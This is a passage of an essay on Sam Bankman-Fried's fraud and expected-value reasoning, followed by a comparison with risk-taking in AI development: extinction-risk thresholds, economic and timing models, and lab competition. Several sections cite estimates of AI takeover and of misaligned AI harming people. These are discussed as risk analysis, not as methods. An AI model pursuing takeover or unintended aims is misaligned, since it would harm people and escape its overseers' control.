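Chappell's defense works against the claim that utilitarians ought to have approved of what Bankman-Fried did, but it would have been less useful for persuading Bankman-Fried himself. According to InsuranceNewsNet's *Sam Bankman-Fried thought he was above basic ethics like ‘don’t lie’*, Ellison testified that he thought utilitarian justifications for rules such as "don't steal" "didn't work". On her account, he knew the prudent position and had rejected it. Following Chappell's argument means trusting other people's record over one's own estimate, which is hardest for overconfident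 people and unnecessary for those who think stealing is wrong in itself.

### Did the philosophy cause the fraud?

On 17 November 2022, 80,000 Hours added a notice to the interview saying that it had presented Bankman-Fried as a positive example and no longer endorsed this, "to say the least". It was less clear whether his ideas about risk had led to the crime. The best evidence came from Ellison's testimony at the trial in October 2023. Ellison, who had run Alameda and had been Bankman-Fried's girlfriend, testified under a cooperation agreement, so she had some reason to stress his influence over her.

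Accounts of Ellison's best-known remark differ. According to The Block's *Inside the trial*, she said that Bankman-Fried called himself "truly risk neutral" and that he would flip a coin that might destroy the world as long as the other side would make it "more than twice as good". Molly White's *The FTX trial, day five* gives the same condition, but Weiss (2023), who covered the trial for *Fortune*, has only "twice as good". Ellison probably said "more than twice", because at exactly twice as good a fair coin only breaks even, and a risk-neutral person has no reason to flip it. That wording also matches a smaller bet she described, reported by Michigan Public (2023), in which he would risk losing $10 million for an equal chance of winning more than $10 million.

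Caroline Ellison's testimony about Alameda's investments is more telling than what Bankman-Fried said about hypothetical coin flips. In 2021 he asked her to work out what might happen if the firm put another $3 billion into venture investments under a list of bad scenarios, including a fall in the price of FTT, the token FTX had issued. According to White, she concluded that the investments would make it "much less likely or almost impossible" for Alameda to repay its loans if its lenders called them all in at once. She believed Alameda would then have to use FTX customers' money. He made the investments anyway. In 2022 the crypto market crashed, lenders recalled some of their loans, and she testified that he directed her to repay them with customer funds.

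Ellison also thought that his ethics had changed hers. She testified that when she joined Alameda, she would not have believed she would later send lenders false balance sheets or take customers' money (Fortune, 2023).

Judge Kaplan took a similar view of Bankman-Fried's character at sentencing. Besides the remark about flipping a coin over life on earth, he said that Bankman-Fried had known his conduct was criminal and regretted making a very bad bet on the likelihood of getting caught. Kaplan presided over the whole trial, so his opinion deserves weight, but he was judging how dangerous the defendant was and did not need to decide where the appetite for risk came from.

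William MacAskill, the philosopher who first pitched Bankman-Fried on earning money to donate it, thinks hubris and attitude explain Bankman-Fried's conduct more than calculation does. There are good reasons to agree. Anyone who seriously estimated the expected value of taking customers' deposits would have had to include the chance of being caught and the damage that would do to every cause Bankman-Fried funded. He told the jury that his biggest mistake was not having a dedicated risk management team, and that he was surprised to learn in October 2022 that Alameda owed FTX $8 billion. The jury rejected his claim of good faith, but even by his own account he was not keeping track of the numbers he would have needed for such an estimate.

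The philosophy could have influenced Bankman-Fried even if he didn't consult it for every decision. Naik observes that founders usually become more cautious as their companies grow, partly because they have a fortune to lose. Someone who thinks good is linear in money lacks this reason for caution, and a favorable bet may look much the same to him with $5 billion at stake as with $5 million. Naik's explanation is compatible with MacAskill's, since hubris does more damage in a person who has argued himself out of the usual reasons for caution. It explains the reckless investments better than the lying, which Naik does not blame on the movement at all. He thinks effective altruists emphasize honesty more than most groups do.

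### The repayment argument

Bankman-Fried still says he is innocent. In October 2026 he described FTX as "a legitimate and successful business" that had suffered a run on the bank, McKay reports. One of his main arguments on appeal was that his investments were sound and that customers would have got their money back in time. Some of the investments did turn out very well, and White notes that FTX's stake in the AI company Anthropic substantially helped to repay customers. By July 2026 the bankruptcy estate had paid customers 105 percent of their allowed claims, according to EconoTimes' *Bankman-Fried’s $11.02 Billion Forfeiture Stands Apart From FTX Payouts* (2026). But those claims use cryptocurrency prices from the day of the bankruptcy filing, so customers missed the later rise in the value of their coins.

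The federal appeals court in New York upheld Bankman-Fried's conviction and sentence on 12 June 2026, along with an order to forfeit about $11 billion. The opinion, published as FindLaw's *United States of America v. Samuel Bankman-Fried*, relies on *Kousisis v. United States* to answer the repayment argument. In that 2025 case, the Supreme Court held that a person who gets money through a significant lie commits fraud, whether or not they want the victim to end up poorer. The appeals judges agreed with Kaplan that the fraud on customers was complete once Bankman-Fried moved their deposits to Alameda, however sincerely he expected to pay them back, and that the later value of his investments was irrelevant. At sentencing, Kaplan had compared him to a thief who takes the loot to Las Vegas, wins, and asks for a lighter sentence because he can pay it back.

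A prudent utilitarian should welcome the rule that a sincere belief in repayment is no excuse, because such an excuse would protect the overconfident people who most need deterring. The good returns are also weak evidence of whether the gamble was wise in 2021. Customers had not agreed to the gamble, and they bore much of the risk while Bankman-Fried decided where the profits would go.

The ruling may not be final. Bankman-Fried applied for a presidential pardon the same week, according to ABC News' *Sam Bankman-Fried loses appeal of fraud conviction in FTX case* (2026). He also petitioned the Supreme Court on 10 September. According to Law360's *Bankman-Fried Asks Justices To Review His Fraud Conviction*, he asks whether evidence of victims' losses belongs in prosecutions of this kind, and whether his "crushing fine" is constitutional. The government's response was due on 16 November. The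 question about losses is narrower than his claim to be innocent. If a fraud conviction doesn't depend on loss, he can ask why prosecutors were allowed to tell the jury about victims' losses.

### Wrong, misapplied or an excuse

People who blame expected value for FTX may mean that the principle is wrong, that Bankman-Fried misapplied it, or that he used it as an excuse.

The case that expected value was an excuse rests partly on his own words. According to Futurism, he admitted that the "ethics stuff" was "mostly a front". A Vox reporter had suggested that phrase in messages to him, and he replied that it was not all of it, but a lot. The appeals court also described him spending customers' money on real estate and a lavish lifestyle, which no calculation of the greatest good would justify. But he had argued publicly for near-linear returns to money in 2020, and Ellison heard similar views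 from him in private, so he did not make them up after he was caught. They may still have helped him justify what he wanted to do anyway.

Misapplication of expected value best explains the venture investments. Ellison had told Bankman-Fried how the plan could fail and who would bear the losses, but he went ahead because he judged the bet a good one. He could have seen the problem without giving up expected value if he had taken her analysis seriously and counted what customers could lose.

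The principle itself is harder to judge from FTX, because the fraud was wrong under almost any theory of ethics. The difficult case is one in which the estimates are right, nobody discovers the theft, and the stolen money does far more good than its owners would have done with it. Chappell's prudent utilitarian replies that real people can't know they are in such a case and should never act as if they were. Critics who think customers have a right to their own money say the theft would be wrong even then, and their objection to FTX doesn't depend on its collapse.

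## The comparison with risk-taking in AI development

A commenter on Naik's November 2022 post, who had taken the psychologist Amos Tversky's decision-making class at Stanford in the late 1980s, thought that people working on AI safety were reasoning much as Bankman-Fried had. The commenter objected to treating prosperity or longer lives as compensation for a risk of human extinction, an approach that seemed "orders of magnitude more dangerous than anything SBF did". Animals do not evolve simply to gather as many calories per hour as they can, the commenter argued, because they also have to avoid starving on a cold night. An aversion to ruin is therefore often sensible, and the commenter thought people should stop dismissing it as a bias. The argument does not settle how much risk is too much, since an animal that never left its burrow would also starve.

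Nate Silver, a polling analyst and former professional poker player, made the comparison in his 2024 book *On the Edge*. He asked readers to imagine somebody like Bankman-Fried, who had failed so badly with a crypto exchange, having "potentially civilization-altering technology like AI in their hands". In *Nate Silver charts the course of risk-taking* (Confino, 2024), he said Bankman-Fried was "terrible at risk assessment" as well as willing to gamble everything. *On the Edge* also reports that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, thinks AI's upside is too high not to gamble on the risks. Altman can believe that without being risk-neutral, because most people would take some risk for a large enough benefit.

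Dellinger reports that in a November 2026 prison interview, Bankman-Fried put the chance that AI destroys humanity between 10 and 50 percent, "somewhere in the 25% range". Dellinger suggested asking the effective altruists who work in AI what they would sacrifice for the greater good.

Paul Christiano, a member of the OpenAI Foundation's board, gave a higher but conditional figure the same month. He said that building AI as quickly and easily as possible would mean "something like a coin flip" of an AI takeover. Wilkins (2026) reports in *OpenAI Board Member Warns Public They Could Be “Dead or Enslaved”* that Christiano also saw perhaps a 20 percent chance that within a year misaligned AI (AI with aims its makers did not intend) would leave people dead, enslaved or suffering from collateral damage. Both figures cover more than extinction, so they are not directly comparable with Bankman-Fried's.

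### How much risk expected value allows

Suppose that success would make the world *m* times as good as it is now and that failure, with probability *r*, would end it. A linear maximizer, meaning someone both risk-neutral and linear in value, accepts the gamble when

(1 − r) × m > 1, or r < 1 − 1/m.

Under naive expected value, a gamble that would double the world's value is worth taking if the chance of destroying the world is below 50 percent. For a hundredfold gain, the limit is 99 percent. At Bankman-Fried's 25 percent, AI would only have to make the world a little over a third better to justify the risk by this reasoning.

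Most people's limits are far lower. In early 2023 Scott Aaronson, a computer scientist then working on AI safety at OpenAI, said his "Faust parameter" might be as high as 0.02. This was the chance of existential catastrophe he would accept in exchange for the answers to humanity's greatest questions. Some readers mistook it for a forecast. In *Why am I not terrified of AI?*, Aaronson corrected them and separately forecast about a 2 percent chance that the race to build generative AI would play a central part in human extinction. He thought the race at least as likely to play a central part in saving humanity, and favored going ahead with extreme caution.

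Even a 2 percent risk of catastrophe adds up if developers take it again with each new system. Over twenty independent steps, the chance of at least one catastrophe is 1 − 0.98^20, or about 33 percent. If the 2 percent were instead the chance of a single flaw that would appear at the first step, the other nineteen would add no risk. A linear maximizer would accept every step that made the world at least 2.04 percent better. After twenty steps at that minimum, a surviving world would be about one and a half times as good.

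On his blog, Astral Codex Ten, Scott Alexander used the Kelly criterion to argue for caution. He wrote that a gambler never stakes everything, even on a great bet, and that pursuing a technology which could destroy the world is "betting 100%". Some of his readers replied that AI research is many small bets, because developers can try one system, see how it goes and then decide on the next. This is a good reply if developers learn from each step and are willing to stop. But smaller steps do not reduce the stake in Kelly's sense, because a catastrophe at any step would still take everything.

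Kelly's rule fits investment in AI much better, since investors can choose how much to risk. In *big techs big bets on the singularity*, Goertzel argues that even someone certain that human-level AI will arrive in 2029 should not want the whole financial system to depend on the exact month it arrives.

### Growth against extinction

In *The A.I. Dilemma* (2023), the economist Charles Jones works out how much extinction risk might be worth taking for faster growth. In the simpler of the paper's two models, using AI raises consumption by 10 percent a year and carries a 1 percent chance each year of killing everyone. He says he made these numbers up for illustration. In this model, society should keep using AI until a year of life is worth ten times a person's annual consumption, because the growth rate is ten times the risk. In the United States, a year of life is worth about $250,000 and a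 person consumes about $40,000 a year, so the ratio today is about six. It rises as people get richer, because they have more to lose and gain less from each extra dollar.

The satisfaction people get from consumption rises at a rate that depends on γ, a number that measures how fast extra consumption loses its value. When γ is 1, satisfaction grows with the logarithm of consumption, as in Bernoulli's account. When γ is 2 or 3, satisfaction levels off toward a ceiling.

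| γ | Years of AI use | Consumption at the end | Total extinction risk accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40 | 55 times today's | 33% |
| 2 | 4.5 | 1.57 times | 4% |
| 3 | 2.4 | 1.27 times | 2% |

At γ = 0, where every extra dollar is worth as much as the last, society would never stop. As in Cowen's game, expected welfare would keep growing (here eventually by about 9 percent a year) while the chance of survival shrank toward zero.

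All of these answers come from maximizing expected welfare, the principle Bankman-Fried told Cowen he felt strongly about. A person can hold that principle and still refuse any extinction risk above 2 percent. The difference between 2 percent and 33 percent comes entirely from how much good the extra consumption does.

The result is just as sensitive to the risk estimate. If the annual risk is 2 percent instead of 1, the ratio falls to five, which is below today's six, so society should stop at once in all three rows of the table. That includes the γ = 1 row, where society should run AI for forty years if the risk is 1 percent.

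Jones's second model has a single, one-time risk and lets AI lengthen lives. With γ at 2 and 10 percent growth, the acceptable risk is 4.9 percent. Even infinite consumption raises it only to 7.1 percent, because satisfaction has a ceiling. But if AI also halves the death rate, so that people live 200 years on average instead of 100, the acceptable risk at 10 percent growth rises to 29 percent, because extra years don't lose their value in this model as extra consumption does. In a simpler version with no discounting of the future, doubling everyone's lifespan justifies a risk of up to 50 percent, the same limit that the linear maximizer's formula gives for *m* = 2.

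Jones treats a 10 percent chance that everyone dies as no worse than the certain death of 10 percent of the population, and acknowledges that many people would disagree. A commenter on *chad jones paper modeling ai and x risk vs growth* objected that the model "massively overvalues options that risk extinction". If AI brings only wealth, giving more weight to future generations lowers the acceptable risk toward zero. But if AI also lengthens lives, the acceptable risk can rise above 90 percent, because every later generation gets the extra years too.

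### Surgery or Russian roulette

The philosopher Nick Bostrom makes a case for accepting high risks that involves no extra worlds and no future generations. Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, considers only people alive today, who have about 40 years left on average. Superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any human, might cure aging and hold everyone's death rate at that of a healthy 20-year-old, which would give them about 1,400 years. Launching it immediately would therefore raise life expectancy if

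(1 − r) × 1,400 > 40,

that is, if the risk of killing everyone is below about 97 percent. This is the linear maximizer's formula again, with *m* = 35 and years of life in place of worlds. If people would gain only 20 years, the limit is 33 percent.

Critics have compared building superintelligence to Russian roulette. Bostrom thinks risky heart surgery is a better comparison, because a patient who refuses the operation will die of the disease. Declining the bet in Cowen's game keeps the Earth for certain, but forgoing superintelligence leaves about 170,000 people dying every day and humanity exposed to other dangers. If refusing AI leaves a 10 percent chance of some other catastrophe, and successful AI would remove it, the highest risk of destruction a linear maximizer would accept for a doubling rises from 50 to 55 percent.

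Bostrom recognizes that few people value twice as many years of life exactly twice as much. Most would refuse a coin flip between doubling their remaining lifespan and dying at once, even with $10,000 added to the prize. He allows for this by counting each additional year as worth slightly less than the one before, using a curve from health economics. In the simple comparison above, this would lower the limit only from 97 to about 93 percent, because 1,400 years is so much more than 40.

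The 97 percent figure compares launching now with never launching, and patients usually have a third option. A reply on the newsletter of the Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström, Häggström's Substack, points out that people generally postpone an operation until it is safe. Suppose waiting lowers the risk from *r₀* to *r₁* but loses a fraction *d* of the value of success. Waiting is better when

(1 − r₁) × (1 − d) > 1 − r₀.

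If waiting reduces the risk from 20 to 10 percent, it is worthwhile as long as it loses less than about 11 percent of the value. If people have 40 years left on average, roughly 2.5 percent of them die in each year of waiting, so this reduction would justify a delay of up to about four and a half years.

In Bostrom's fuller models, the best delay is usually a few years or less, unless the initial risk is very high and safety research is slow. It is often best to reach the necessary capability quickly and then pause before deployment, since researchers can learn most from the finished system. Houlden's extension of Jones's model, *‘The AI Dilemma: Growth vs Existential Risk’*, also allows for pauses, and a correction in August 2025 showed that pausing was sometimes optimal.

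Leaving out future generations affects the answer more than any of these details. If humanity's future would last a million years, a five-year delay would lose one part in 200,000 of it, so lowering the extinction risk by a thousandth of a percentage point would more than make up for the delay. Bostrom argued in 2003 that very long delays could be worthwhile if future generations count. He says in a preface to the online forum version of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* that he set this question aside and left out other important factors.

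In *How worried should we be about extinction risk from AI?*, the mathematician Timothy Gowers (2026) makes a similar calculation about safety research, writing that reducing the risk of extinction by 0.1 percent would save more than eight million lives in expectation. His calculation is as linear as Bankman-Fried's, but it favors caution. A risk-neutral person who counts future people equally, as a Benthamite does, has a strong reason to wait if waiting makes AI safer.

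### Who sets the odds and who takes the risk

Cowen could stipulate a 51 percent chance of winning, but nobody can do that for AI, and experts can be badly wrong even about physics they have studied closely. Nielsen (2026), in *Which Future?*, gives the example of the 1954 Castle Bravo nuclear test, whose designers expected a yield of 6 megatons and got 15. The unexpected fallout caused many deaths. But people can change the odds of an AI catastrophe, whereas Cowen's player could only accept or refuse the bet. Christiano's coin flip applies to the fastest possible development, so it is partly an argument for going more slowly.

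The parallel is closer on consent, because most people have no more say in how much risk AI companies take than FTX's customers had in Bankman-Fried's bets. Heart patients can decide for themselves whether to risk surgery, but a superintelligence launch would impose its risk on everybody. Bostrom notes that the old and the sick would benefit from an earlier launch than the young and healthy would, and Jones finds that poor people have reason to accept more risk than rich people. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) raises the possibility that a few people with exceptionally low risk aversion will make the decision. In Jones's first model, leaders with a risk aversion (γ) of 1 would accept a 33 percent risk on the public's behalf, while a public with a γ of 3 would accept only 2 percent.

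Häggström fears that politicians will take Bostrom's paper literally as a guide to policy. In *full speed ahead*, he calls arguing for faster AI development "abhorrent" in the present circumstances. Bostrom says his analysis does not by itself imply any particular policy.

### Competition and the cost of delay

Developers can defend building AI without being risk-neutral. One defense is that delaying AI would lead to more deaths. Jack Clark, a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic, relayed Bostrom's version of this argument in his newsletter, *Import AI 445* (Clark, 2026). The other defense is competition. One of Alexander's readers argued that a gambler can walk away from the casino, but a researcher who gives up on AI may leave it to people with "less sense and fewer scruples".

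Suppose a rival will build a dangerous system whatever anyone else does, with a 20 percent chance of catastrophe, and a more careful company could build it first with a 15 percent chance. Even a very cautious person should want the careful company to go ahead, though they would never accept a 15 percent risk if nobody else were building. Wilkins asks why Christiano sits on OpenAI's board if he thinks AI is so dangerous. One possible answer, by similar reasoning, is that he might reduce the risk more from inside the company.

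The argument depends heavily on the company's estimate of its own carefulness. If its entry makes everyone hurry and raises the risk to 22 percent, the company has made things worse. Every company in the race can believe it is the careful one, but they cannot all be right. Bankman-Fried's confidence in his own estimates is a more useful warning here than his risk neutrality, because a developer who hates risk can make the same mistake.

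An enforceable agreement to slow down would weaken the argument from competition, because no company could say that a rival would build the system anyway. Bostrom warns that some parties might cheat and that a temporary pause might become permanent. Those are reasons to include inspections and an end date in any agreement. With those terms, a company that says it is racing only because others are would have a reason to support the agreement.
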